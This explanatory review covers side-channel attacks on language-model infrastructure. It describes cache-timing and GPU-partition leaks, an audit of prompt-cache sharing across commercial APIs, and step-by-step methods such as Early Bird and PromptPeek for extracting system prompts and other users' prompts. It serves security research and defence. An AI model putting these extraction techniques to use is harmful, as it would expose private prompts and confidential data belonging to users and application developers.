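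The attack also can't distinguish a pooling layer, which shrinks the image, from a convolution that skips positions. In two of ResNet-50's four types of module, the pauses were too short to reveal the shortcuts. The tests were easier than a real attack would be, because attacker and victim ran on different cores of one four-core workstation, under the same operating system, and the victim used a single thread. Yan and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that an attacker can get a program onto the victim's chip in a cloud.

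### Reading text from the same cache

Flush+Reload can also reveal a language model's input and output. The model first looks up each token in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token in the vocabulary. Programs for running models on a personal computer usually map the model file into memory, so any other program that opens the file shares that memory. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a spy program repeatedly tests one cache line from every row to see which tokens the model has just looked up.

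The model looks up each output token as it produces the next one, so the spy program can recover the output tokens in order. The model processes the prompt's tokens together, so the spy program can detect which tokens the prompt contains but not their order. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to correct errors in the recovered output, and another to use that output as context for putting the prompt's tokens in order.

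Across five victim models, the recovered output was 94.8 per cent similar to the original, measured character by character, and the recovered prompts were 82.7 per cent similar. For prompts of about 200 tokens, the similarity was only about a third, although the recovered text usually kept the meaning. The second language model also relied a good deal on guessing. In one test, it reached a similarity of 55 per cent from the output alone, compared with 76 per cent when it also had the prompt's cache traces.

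Gao and colleagues tested the attack on ten programs. It worked on all ten when the model ran on the main processor, and on nine when the model used a graphics processor, because those nine still did the table lookup on the main processor. The spy program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the victim's computer and be able to read the model file.

Other attacks on local devices require physical proximity. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering prompts from a device's electromagnetic emissions. The recovered text was close in meaning to the original across 1,024 prompts, but the examples all asked the model to repeat "hello" and one other word, so there was little to recover besides that word.

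### Graphics processors

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), where Cache Telepathy doesn't apply. A GPU runs a network as a series of small programs called kernels, often more than ten per layer. DeepSniffer, which Hu and colleagues published in 2020, reconstructs the layers from the kernels' timing and memory traffic. An early version, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), explains that the method borrows from speech recognition. A speech recogniser combines the sound of a word with the likelihood that it follows the previous one, and DeepSniffer similarly combines a kernel's behaviour with the usual order of layers. Its targets were devices outside the data centre, such as computers in cars, which an attacker might be able to take apart.

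When several customers share a GPU, their programs take turns by default. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by running a kernel that only counts and takes slightly longer than one turn. The kernel's measured time therefore includes the victim's turn in the middle, and the lengths of these turns form a pattern. The attack used these patterns to identify which of 20 known image models the victim was training, with an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications) of 94 per cent. The score fell to 50 per cent in the worst case when a varying number of other programs also used the GPU.

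Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) is supposed to provide stronger separation. It divides a data-centre GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own computing units, memory and slices of the cache. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) confirmed that one partition can't push another's data out of the cache on an H100. But launching a kernel triggers a memory barrier, a command that makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. These barriers reach the other partitions and slow down one type of read there. An attacker in one partition can time these reads to detect when a victim in another launches kernels, then use the pattern to recognise the victim's language model and estimate how many tokens it reads and writes.

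Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found another leak between partitions on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU with a main processor. The GH200 moves frequently used data into the GPU's memory automatically, and one driver handles these moves for all partitions. When the victim keeps the driver busy, the attacker's own data takes longer to move. The attacker could use these delays to identify, with up to 94 per cent accuracy, which of 20 language models the victim was running. A classifier trained on one cloud's machine and tested on another's was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

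That second classifier relies on the burst of activity when a model loads, so the attacker has to be monitoring when the victim starts the model. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated how many tokens a small model processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they detected the end of each answer by the activity of the program shutting down. A commercial server keeps running between answers, so it would not produce that signal.

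Giving each customer a whole GPU doesn't always help either. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put attacker and victim on separate GPUs in one server. Both GPUs reach the server's main memory through the same controller, so the attacker's reads slow down while the victim is sending data there. If the victim's model is too large for its GPU and constantly moves data to main memory, the slowdown lasts as long as the model is generating an answer. From the duration, the attacker could rank answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). For models that give short refusals, the attacker could also detect refusals with up to 95.5 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on other answers.

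The complete attack worked on only about two-thirds of newly started victim programs. It yielded nothing useful against the serving program vLLM with the caching software LMCache, a setup typical of commercial services, because the transfers came in short bursts.

Apart from DeepSniffer, these GPU attacks recover less of a model's design than Cache Telepathy does. They either identify a model the attacker has already recorded or estimate how much text a model processed. Identification doesn't work on a secret model with a new design, because the attacker has no recording to compare it with.

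### Who could get this access

These attacks all require running code on the victim's machine or placing equipment near it, so a customer of a hosted API can't carry them out through the API. The customer could try to rent space on the same hardware, which is possible only if the provider runs its model on machines that the cloud company also rents to others. Yan and colleagues point out that services such as Amazon SageMaker accept customers' own code, so an attacker's program can pass for an ordinary machine-learning job. Companies that run their own models on part of a rented GPU are more exposed than large providers that fill whole servers with their own models.

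### What isolation protects against

Intel's server chips can divide the last-level cache between programs, which blocks Cache Telepathy. Gao and colleagues note that consumer chips generally lack this feature. On a personal computer, a program can instead avoid mapping the model file into memory. In their tests, this made loading 17 per cent slower and used about 32 per cent more memory when several copies of the model ran at once. Programs can also still share memory in other ways.

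MIG divides the GPU's main resources, but the barriers, the counters that track data use and the driver still connect the partitions. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's documentation describes cache attacks as mitigated in its confidential-computing system, for which MIG is an official configuration. They could not test MIG with confidential computing because Nvidia had not yet released a driver for the combination.

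Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the GH200 leak a security issue, because the information was coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the company's high-speed connection between processors. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. There is also evidence against Nvidia's assumption about who shares NVLink, since *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev, 2025) had found leakage over it between virtual machines on Google Cloud.

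Using a dedicated machine prevents every attack that depends on renting space next to the victim. Placing customers on separate memory controllers is a cheaper defence against the attack by Song and colleagues, and it reduced the victim's effect on the attacker's reads from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. Neither measure protects against the machine's operator.

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud operator can't read it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) gives a reported slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent on the H100. But encryption doesn't hide which parts of memory a program uses. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack on Intel's version of confidential computing, TDX. The operator tracks the tokenizer, the software that splits a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table. The operator first sends known prompts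 to learn where the table's entries are, then watches which ones the tokenizer reads for the victim's prompt. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90 per cent similar to the originals.

Intel does address some side channels in TDX. TDX has countermeasures against single-stepping, in which the operator interrupts a protected program after every instruction to observe it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that researchers have bypassed these countermeasures. To stop TDXRay, developers would have to rewrite the tokenizer to use memory in the same pattern for every prompt.

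## The audit that found shared prompt caches in commercial APIs

A customer who can't run programs on a provider's hardware may still share a prompt cache with the provider's other customers. In 2024 it was hard to find out which providers shared caches this way. Some had announced prompt caching but did not always explain whose requests shared a cache, and others might have been using it unannounced. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers from the outside in September and October 2024.

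The audit distinguished three levels of cache sharing. With per-user caching, a request can reuse only text that the same user sent earlier, so a cache hit reveals nothing about anyone else. With per-organisation caching, everyone on an organisation's account shares a cache. An employee could test whether the chief executive had sent a particular document, but the organisation at least controls who its members are. With global caching, all the provider's customers share a cache, and anyone with an account can test for anyone else's prompts.

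### How the audit worked

The researchers used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. Their prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into one token per letter. The victim's account sent a random prompt. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers timed the reply. For comparison, they also timed replies to fresh random prompts. Two random prompts have less than one chance in 10²⁵ of sharing even their first 15 letters, so a fresh prompt had practically no chance of hitting the cache by accident.

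The researchers limited each reply to one token, so the total response time equaled the time to first token. For more than half of the APIs, they could also read the server's own timing, often from undocumented response headers.

The researchers collected 250 timings with each procedure, in random order so that a busy period would affect both. Every timing used new letters, so they could repeat the measurement as often as necessary, which an attacker interested in one particular text can't do.

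If the provider doesn't share a cache between the two accounts, the shared opening makes no difference, and both sets of timings come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Suppose there are only five timings of each kind, in milliseconds:

- shared opening: 210, 230, 250, 260, 400
- fresh prompt: 240, 380, 390, 410, 450

For any time t, the test compares the share of replies in each group that arrived within t. Within 260 milliseconds, four of the five replies in the first group had arrived but only one of the five in the second, a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The test statistic D is the largest such gap:

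D = max over t of [F_shared(t) − F_fresh(t)],

where F is the share of replies that arrived within t. No other time gives a larger gap here, so D = 0.6. The test is one-sided because it counts only gaps in the direction that caching would produce, with the shared openings faster. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is useful because a few replies are always extremely slow. One slow reply among 250 can change D by at most 0.004, however slow it is.

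The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no caching. For two groups of n timings and a gap of k/n, it is

p = C(2n, n − k) / C(2n, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example, n = 5 and k = 3, so p = C(10, 2) / C(10, 5) = 45/252, or about 0.18. Chance alone would produce such a gap in almost one experiment in five. Even if every reply in the first group had been faster than every reply in the second, p would be 1/252, or 0.004, because there are so few timings. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap of 0.27 is enough to bring p below 10⁻⁸.

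Gu and colleagues used a significance level of 10⁻⁸, where many fields use 0.05. Fahey (2026), who used the same threshold in a later audit, *CacheProbe*, says it was chosen to avoid false positives when network timings are noisy. Gu and colleagues also tested 22 models across the 17 providers, so at a level of 0.05 they could expect about one false positive even if no provider cached anything. They also divided the threshold by the number of tests they ran at each stage, which lowered it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ in some cases.

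The audit's strict significance level excludes evidence that most researchers would accept. In one test of cache sharing between DeepInfra's customers, the victim's account sent each prompt only once, and p was 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, which was too high to count. When the account sent each prompt five times, p fell to 7.5 × 10⁻³⁸.

Repeating the victim's prompt helps when a provider has several servers with separate caches and sends each request to one of them at random. Gu and colleagues therefore tried one, five and 25 victim requests, and stopped at the first significant result. They first checked for any caching by sending identical prompts from one account. They continued only if they found some, testing prompts with different endings, then two users in one organisation, and finally two separate organisations.

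A test with 25 victim requests used about 34 million tokens (250 × 27 × 5,000) and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

### What the researchers found

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers and global sharing at seven. OpenAI appears twice in the table because its chat and embedding models behaved differently.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision, customer's clock | Average precision, server's clock |
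|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| DeepInfra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.84 | – |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.80 | – |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
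| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Organisation | 1 | 0.84 | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Organisation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

A tiny p-value only shows that the two sets of timings differ. Average precision measures how well a single timing separates them, which matters more to an attacker. The calculation ranks all the timings from fastest to slowest. At each timing from the shared-opening group, it takes the fraction of the list so far that belongs to that group, then averages these fractions. In the five-timing example they are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, and the average is 0.84, the same as for Anthropic and DeepInfra. Guessing gives about 0.5 when the groups are the same size.

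Replicate's score of 1.00 means that a single timing could tell the groups apart. Its p-value, 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰, is the smallest that 250 timings of each kind can give, so every reply to a shared opening was faster than every reply to a fresh prompt. At the other providers the timings overlapped, but the fastest replies were almost always cache hits. An attacker who trusted only those would get few false positives but miss many cached texts. In practice a larger share of the positive results would be wrong than in the audit, because few of an attacker's guesses would be in the cache.

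Some of the overlap comes from requests that reached a server without the cached text. In one run that Gu and colleagues published, they sent the same prompt to OpenAI's embedding model 25 times in a row. Nineteen replies took between 76 and 280 milliseconds, and six took between 32 and 39. The first fast reply was the tenth. Someone who sends a document to such a service once therefore leaves it cached on only one server, and an attacker's single probe will probably reach a different one. Text that an application sends with every request, such as its standing instructions, is much easier to detect.

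At the three providers where the researchers varied prompt length, average precision was fairly high and stable for prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance as the prompts got shorter. It fell in the same way when they kept the prompts at 1,000 tokens and shortened the shared opening. They found no clear relationship between average precision and model size, even though caching saves more computation in a larger model, possibly because providers run larger models on more processors.

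### The design of OpenAI's embedding model

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. OpenAI had not published the architecture of its embedding model text-embedding-3-small. The audit revealed part of it, because only some architectures allow a cache hit when two prompts start the same way but end differently.

The sentences "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank burst after the storm" begin with the same two words. In a decoder-only network, later words don't affect earlier ones, so the server can reuse the keys and values for "The bank". In an encoder, every token attends to the whole text, so the later words change how the network represents "bank", and therefore its keys and values in every layer after the first. The server can't reuse the stored results unless the whole text is identical.

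Almost all chat models are decoder-only, so a cache hit on a shared opening reveals nothing new about their architecture. Embedding models may or may not be decoder-only. Text-embedding-3-small replied faster when only the first 95 per cent of a prompt matched an earlier one, so Gu and colleagues concluded that it is decoder-only, assuming it is a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

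A server could also have responded quickly because it matched the text to a similar earlier one and returned that text's stored embedding. The researchers ruled this out by checking that changing a text's ending changed its embedding.

The researchers also noticed that fast and slow replies to the same prompt contained slightly different numbers, typically differing by 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each position. They suggest that the server stored the cached keys and values at lower numerical precision. If so, a reply's content, as well as its timing, could reveal a cache hit. An attacker could send a text several times and check whether the first reply already contained the cached version's numbers. However, some slow replies also differed from the usual result, perhaps because they came from different processors.

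Separate caches for each customer don't hide a model's architecture, since a customer can run this test on their own prompts. To hide it, the provider would have to turn caching off or delay the replies to cached prompts. The test reveals only one fact about the type of network, and nothing about its size or weights.

### Limits of the audit

The researchers used only strings of random letters as prompts, all sent from their own accounts. They showed that one customer could detect another's text under these conditions, but they did not recover any real customer's prompt. A cache hit also doesn't identify who sent the text. The researchers considered recovering unknown text one token at a time, but in preliminary experiments they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token.

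The audit found no caching at the other nine providers, with p-values between 0.17 and 0.96, but that doesn't prove there was none. DeepSeek's API reported how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. These counts confirmed that the researchers' prompts were producing hits and that, as DeepSeek had stated, users did not share a cache. But the timings showed no significant difference, even when the researchers tested for one in either direction. A provider with a similar system that didn't report the counts would have appeared to have no cache.

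The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, which stated that users shared caches within an organisation but not beyond it. This is good evidence that the test can identify the correct level of sharing where timing differences exist.

The researchers tested only one chat model from most providers, usually a small or cheap one, and the two OpenAI results show that models from the same company can differ. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, where the audit found no caching. The paper discloses this and states that the researchers tested Together in the same way as the other providers and that Together did not see the results before publication.

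### Disclosure and a later test

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching, and gave the providers at least 60 days before publication. To the researchers' knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending global cache sharing or updating their documentation. OpenAI stopped global sharing in its embedding API before the paper came out. The researchers did not ask for changes to per-organisation caching that a provider had documented, because they did not consider it a vulnerability.

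Fahey retested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between 12 November and 8 December 2025, using 250 pairs of timings per test and prompts of 4,096 tokens. He found no sign that the two accounts shared a cache when they contacted the providers directly. The p-value for Fireworks was 0.61, compared with 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a different model in 2024.

The timings alone would be weak evidence that OpenAI does not share caches between accounts, because they also did not show the caching that does occur within one account (p = 0.13). But OpenAI's API now reports cached tokens, and those counts showed hits within the account and none between accounts. On Groq, where the 2024 audit had found no caching, the reported counts showed hits within an account even though those replies were slower on average than replies to fresh prompts. Fahey's victim account sent each prompt only once, so the test could have missed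 sharing of the kind that took 25 requests to detect in OpenAI's embedding model.

### Who shares a cache in late 2026

Most large providers now state who can share a cache and how long entries last. The table summarises current documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Fireworks and DeepInfra, as well as Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

| Provider | Requests that can share a cache | Lifetime of an entry |
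|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Same organisation and processing region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, as the customer chooses |
| OpenAI, earlier models | Same organisation and processing region | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |
| Anthropic | Same workspace, or same organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, as the customer chooses |
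| Google, automatic caching | Same project | At most 24 hours |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Same subscription | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |
| Fireworks, shared service | Same account | Several minutes to several hours |
| DeepInfra | Same account and model | Until a period without use, or a fixed 5 minutes or 1 hour |

This table includes four of the seven providers where Gu and colleagues found global cache sharing: OpenAI, Microsoft, Fireworks and DeepInfra. All four now describe caches that are shared less widely, and Fireworks gives timing attacks as a reason for keeping accounts separate.

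Anthropic's workspaces are subdivisions of an organisation, so a company can give two departments separate caches, but it would lose that separation if it moved to Amazon Bedrock. Google's projects serve a similar purpose. Google's automatic caching is on by default for Gemini 2.5 and newer models, and an administrator can turn it off for a project.

Cache entries now tend to last longer than they did at the time of the audit. When OpenAI announced prompt caching, it promised to remove entries within an hour of their last use. On older models that support both shorter and 24-hour retention, organisations now get 24 hours by default unless they have arranged for OpenAI to retain no data. DeepSeek, which keeps its cache on disk, usually clears unused entries after a few hours to a few days.

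A longer cache lifetime gives an attacker more time to find a victim's text, but the attacker must also wait longer before repeating a probe.

Colleagues and users of the same application can still probe one another within these boundaries. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that customers of a reseller can too, because the provider may treat them all as one account.

Fireworks also rents out dedicated deployments, in which one customer has processors to itself. By default, all requests to such a deployment share one cache, including those from different users of the customer's application. Fireworks acknowledges that this carries "a minor risk of a timing attack". The customer can prevent the attack by sending a different isolation key, a form of cache salt, for each user.

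## Recovering another customer's prompt piece by piece

Gu and colleagues tested only for text they had sent themselves. To reconstruct an unknown prompt, an attacker has to guess it piece by piece, as in the password attack, and add each guess that hits the cache to the recovered text.

Each letter of the password had only 26 possible values, but a model's vocabulary may contain 128,256 tokens, too many to try at every position. Attackers therefore use their own language model to rank the likely continuations.

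### Stealing a system prompt with a clock

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, attacked a chatbot they had built on SGLang, an open-source serving program that can reuse the opening of a cached prompt up to the last matching token. Their target was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. The attacker first asked the chatbot an ordinary question, which loaded the system prompt into the cache. The attacker then sent guesses at the system prompt's opening directly to the server, which also accepted requests that did not contain the system prompt.

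One matching token saves only the time needed to compute it. Song and colleagues estimate this at 45 microseconds or more for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 processor, and about 450 microseconds for the compressed 70-billion-parameter model they attacked. Response times drifted too much for a fixed threshold to work well, so with each guess the researchers also timed the same known text followed by a rare token, which was almost certain to miss, and compared the two times. One comparison caught 88 per cent of hits and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of misses. When they made ten comparisons and required more than five to indicate a hit, they caught 99 per cent of hits and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of misses.

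The researchers' own earlier probes could cause cache hits, so they cleared the cache with 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each, which took about five seconds. They then asked the chatbot a question to reload the system prompt, which the chatbot sends with every question.

Song and colleagues generated the guesses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained on a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts after setting aside 200 as targets. Each time a guess missed, their program halved that token's probability and sampled again, stopping after 80 attempts at one position.

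The reported accuracy of token recovery is 89.0 per cent, with an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries per recovered token. Each guess takes ten comparisons, or 20 queries, and 5.57 × 20 is 111.4, so the query count evidently leaves out the requests that cleared and reloaded the cache.

The longest recovery was 81 tokens of instructions for a travel assistant, but most were much shorter. The attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens from the best 100 of the 200 targets and 17.9 from the best 50, so the next 50 averaged only about five. Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries to their predictor and expect a better one to recover more. But their predictor was trained on prompts from the same collection as the targets, an advantage a real attacker might lack.

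### Reading the order of the replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that needs no precise clock. SGLang's default scheduler at the time served the waiting requests with the longest match in the cache first, so the order of the replies showed which of the attacker's guesses had matched.

Suppose the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has recovered the first three words. The attacker quickly sends three groups of requests:

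1. many copies of "Imagine you are %", a dummy request whose last token the victim is very unlikely to have used
2. the candidates "Imagine you are a", "Imagine you are an" and "Imagine you are the"
3. many more copies of the dummy request

The first few dummies keep the processor busy, so everything else queues, and they leave "Imagine you are %" in the cache. The dummies still in the queue now match four cached tokens. "Imagine you are an" also matches four, because the victim's prompt is cached, while the other candidates match only three. The scheduler serves the "an" candidate in its original place, between the two groups of dummies, and leaves the wrong candidates until last. If every candidate is wrong, the scheduler serves them all after the dummies.

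One round is enough to test a candidate, so the attacker doesn't have to clear the cache between guesses and can recover a prompt that the victim sent only once. To find out whether that prompt is still in the cache, the attacker checks whether an earlier wrong guess is still there. The server normally removes the oldest entries first, so if the guess has been removed, the victim's older prompt probably has been too.

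Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model running on one A100. They used 180 prompts from the marketplace PromptBase, 153 prompts that assign the model a role, and 1,000 short instructions. The percentages in the table are averages over the three collections.

| What the attacker already knows | Prompts recovered at least in part | Share of the unknown text recovered | Candidate requests per token (marketplace, role, instruction) |
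|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 81% | 212, 126, 172 |
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 99% | 132, 68, 50 |
| The user's input and the model's answer, but not the template | 98% | 91% | 59, 21, 18 |

The first column of percentages counts partial recoveries as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of the 1,000 instructions but only 56 of the 180 marketplace prompts, which contain emojis, typing errors and irregular layouts.

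A few difficult tokens account for most of the candidates an attacker has to try. More than 90 per cent of tokens took fewer than ten candidates, but "Frank", the start of "Frankish Kingdom" in a history question, took 4,093 without prior knowledge and 24 with it. An attacker who knows the prompt's template can recover private details with very few requests. For a prompt that asked for a fitness plan, 60 requests were enough to find the user's gender, age, weight and height.

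These counts leave out the dummies. The server processed up to 16 requests at a time, and each of the two groups of dummies in a round has to be larger than that, so a round needs at least 34 dummies. The tests behind the table sent one candidate per round, so the true total is at least 35 times the number shown. Sending 40 candidates per round reduces the overhead to less than one dummy per candidate, but wastes some of the candidates.

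PromptPeek also depends on a scheduler that serves requests with longer cache matches first. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that SGLang 0.5.16 serves requests in order of arrival by default, so the order of service doesn't reveal a match, but an attacker can still time the replies.

### Training a better guesser

Both attacks use most of their requests on tokens that the attacker's model ranks low. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OptiLeak*, reduced the number of requests by training that model on text from the victim's field, starting with ordinary questions and answers. They then picked out the tokens it still ranked low, such as "skin" after "Patient presents", which it ranked 478th, and trained it to rank each of these above its own first choice.

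The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model that used PromptPeek's order signal on an SGLang server. The arrows go from the untrained model's results to the trained model's.

| Test questions | Requests per token | Attacks that succeeded within 500 requests | Within 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (finance) | 241 → 19 | 2% → 88% | 54% → 100% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 42 → 22 | 18% → 29% | 95% → 99% |
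| PubMedQA (medical research) | 629 → 209 | 0% → 11% | 68% → 94% |

The improvement on FinanceBench, a factor of 12.48, is by far the largest, probably because its questions are worded so similarly. Nearly all of it came from the first stage of training, which alone reduced the number of requests to 21 per token. But a model trained on finance needed 967 requests per token on PubMedQA, 54 per cent more than the untrained model.

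### When the cache works in blocks

The serving program vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens, and can reuse a block only if all 16 tokens and every earlier block match. A guess with 15 correct tokens in a block therefore gets the same response as a guess with none.

Suppose each unknown token has 10 plausible values. If the server matches single tokens, the attacker needs at most 10 probes for each, or 160 for 16 tokens. If all 16 are in one block, the attacker has to guess them together, and there are 10¹⁶ combinations. At a thousand probes per second, trying them all would take more than 300,000 years.

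The block gives much less protection when the attacker knows most of it. In a clinic's form, 14 of the 16 tokens might be fixed wording and the other two the patient's age and diagnosis. That leaves 10 × 10 = 100 combinations, so the attacker needs at most 100 probes. (The attacker also has to know the wording that follows the two unknown tokens, up to the end of the block.)

| Unknown tokens in the block | Most probes needed, single-token matching | Most probes needed, 16-token blocks |
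|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 million |
| 16 | 160 | 10¹⁶ |

Very predictable wording is also at risk. If the attacker's model has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each token correctly on its first try, it will get a whole 16-token block right about 19 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁶). At 50 per cent per token, the chance is one in 65,536.

InputSnatch, which Zheng, Han and colleagues published in 2024, attacks vLLM's blocks. Song and colleagues, who have a competing attack, say that InputSnatch can extract 16 tokens at a time, but only if the attacker knows the template, and that it cannot clear the attacker's own entries.

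Song and colleagues also simulated their attack on servers that share cached text only in small groups of tokens. Groups of four slowed the attack but did not stop it. As the group size went from one to four, the recovery rate fell from 91.5 to 49 per cent, and the average number of queries per token, including failed attempts, rose from 215 to 471.

### Working backwards from a shared document

Many applications look up relevant documents and insert them into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If each user's own text comes first, ordinary prompt caching can't reuse the documents after it. Some newer software, such as LMCache, stores the computed results for each document separately and reuses them anywhere in a prompt, recomputing part of them to account for the different text in front.

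*Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpliceLeak, an attack that recovers a victim's private text one token at a time, working backwards from a document that attacker and victim share. The attacker sends a prompt containing filler, a guess at the last private token, and the document, in that order. If the guess is right, the server has less to recompute and replies sooner. The attacker then guesses the token before it.

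On vLLM with LMCache, correct guesses got replies about 104 milliseconds sooner, and the attack recovered all ten target tokens in each of 65 tests. But the researchers gave the attacker a list of 21 candidates that always included the right one. Probing each candidate three times takes 63 requests, which is the number they report per token. The perfect score shows that the timing signal was clear, but the tests didn't measure how often a real attacker's list would contain the right token.

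The account of how the attack works also has two gaps. First, the filler has to be exactly as long as the private text before the guessed token, but Sun and colleagues could estimate that length only to within 30 tokens. Second, the filler differs from the victim's text, and a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so it is unclear why one matching token next to the document should make the stored results fit.

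### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores whole answers and reuses them for later requests with a similar meaning. Someone who asks "Recommend a funny film" may get the answer the server stored for "Suggest a comedy". A hit takes milliseconds because the language model doesn't have to run, while a miss can take several seconds.

Song and colleagues attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. Two requests don't need the same wording to match in this cache, so the attacker tests whether anyone has asked about a particular combination of facts rather than recovering the text token by token. In the experiment, the attacker wanted to know whether the victim had requested a meeting agenda about a named patient with a certain condition. The victim worded the request differently each time and also sent requests about other patients, other conditions and unrelated subjects.

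One probe detected 407 of 500 matching requests, or 81.4 per cent. Five differently worded probes detected 477, or 95.4 per cent. The researchers chose wordings close to many possible versions of the request but different enough from one another that a probe was unlikely to hit the attacker's own cached entries. Between rounds, they cleared the cache by sending 1,000 unrelated requests.

With five probes, the attacker also wrongly flagged 15.2 per cent of requests that named the right patient but a different condition, 6.2 per cent of those that named the right condition but a different patient, and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. The first kind of error is the most serious because the attacker would link a real patient to the wrong illness.

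### Reaching a commercial service

The researchers carried out all the reconstructions described here on their own servers. On a commercial service, the attacker must first share a cache with the victim, which now usually means being a colleague, a user of the same application or a customer of the same relay.

An attacker can't steal an application's system prompt through the cache just by using the application, because it puts the real system prompt before everything a user types, so the attacker can't test a guess. Song and colleagues could test guesses only because their server also accepted direct requests that used the same cache. Other users' messages are more exposed, because they come after the same system prompt as the attacker's own.

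A minimum length for caching is another obstacle. If a provider caches nothing under 1,024 tokens, as OpenAI does on its newer models, the attacker gets no signal until the first 1,024 tokens are right. A long system prompt can remove this protection for the messages that follow it, since the application supplies those tokens automatically.

The attacker also has limited time. At 60 requests per minute, they can send 300 requests before a five-minute cache entry expires, which is too few to recover three tokens at Early Bird's average number of requests per token. They can recover many more if entries last for hours or the victim keeps sending the same text.

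On a busy server, the entry may disappear sooner. PromptPeek recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 simulated users active, but recovered much less of each prompt with more users. Each user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second. A server with more memory, or one that moves old entries to disk, would give the attacker more time.

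If a provider spreads requests at random over four servers with separate caches, a correct guess has only a one in four chance of reaching the server that holds the victim's entry. The attacker would need 11 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it, and by then some attempts would probably have hit the attacker's own entries instead. Random spreading also wastes cached text, because requests often reach servers that don't hold it. Providers can avoid this by sending each request to the server that already holds its opening, but this also sends the attacker's correct guesses to the server with the victim's entry.

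Song and colleagues detected single tokens over a local network, which Gu and colleagues could not reliably do on commercial APIs. On a commercial service, Song and colleagues looked for whole documents that the attacker already had. They built a summarising application on DeepSeek's API, with all users on one account, and checked for 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. They counted any reply within two seconds as a hit and were right 89 per cent of the time, with 5 per cent false positives.

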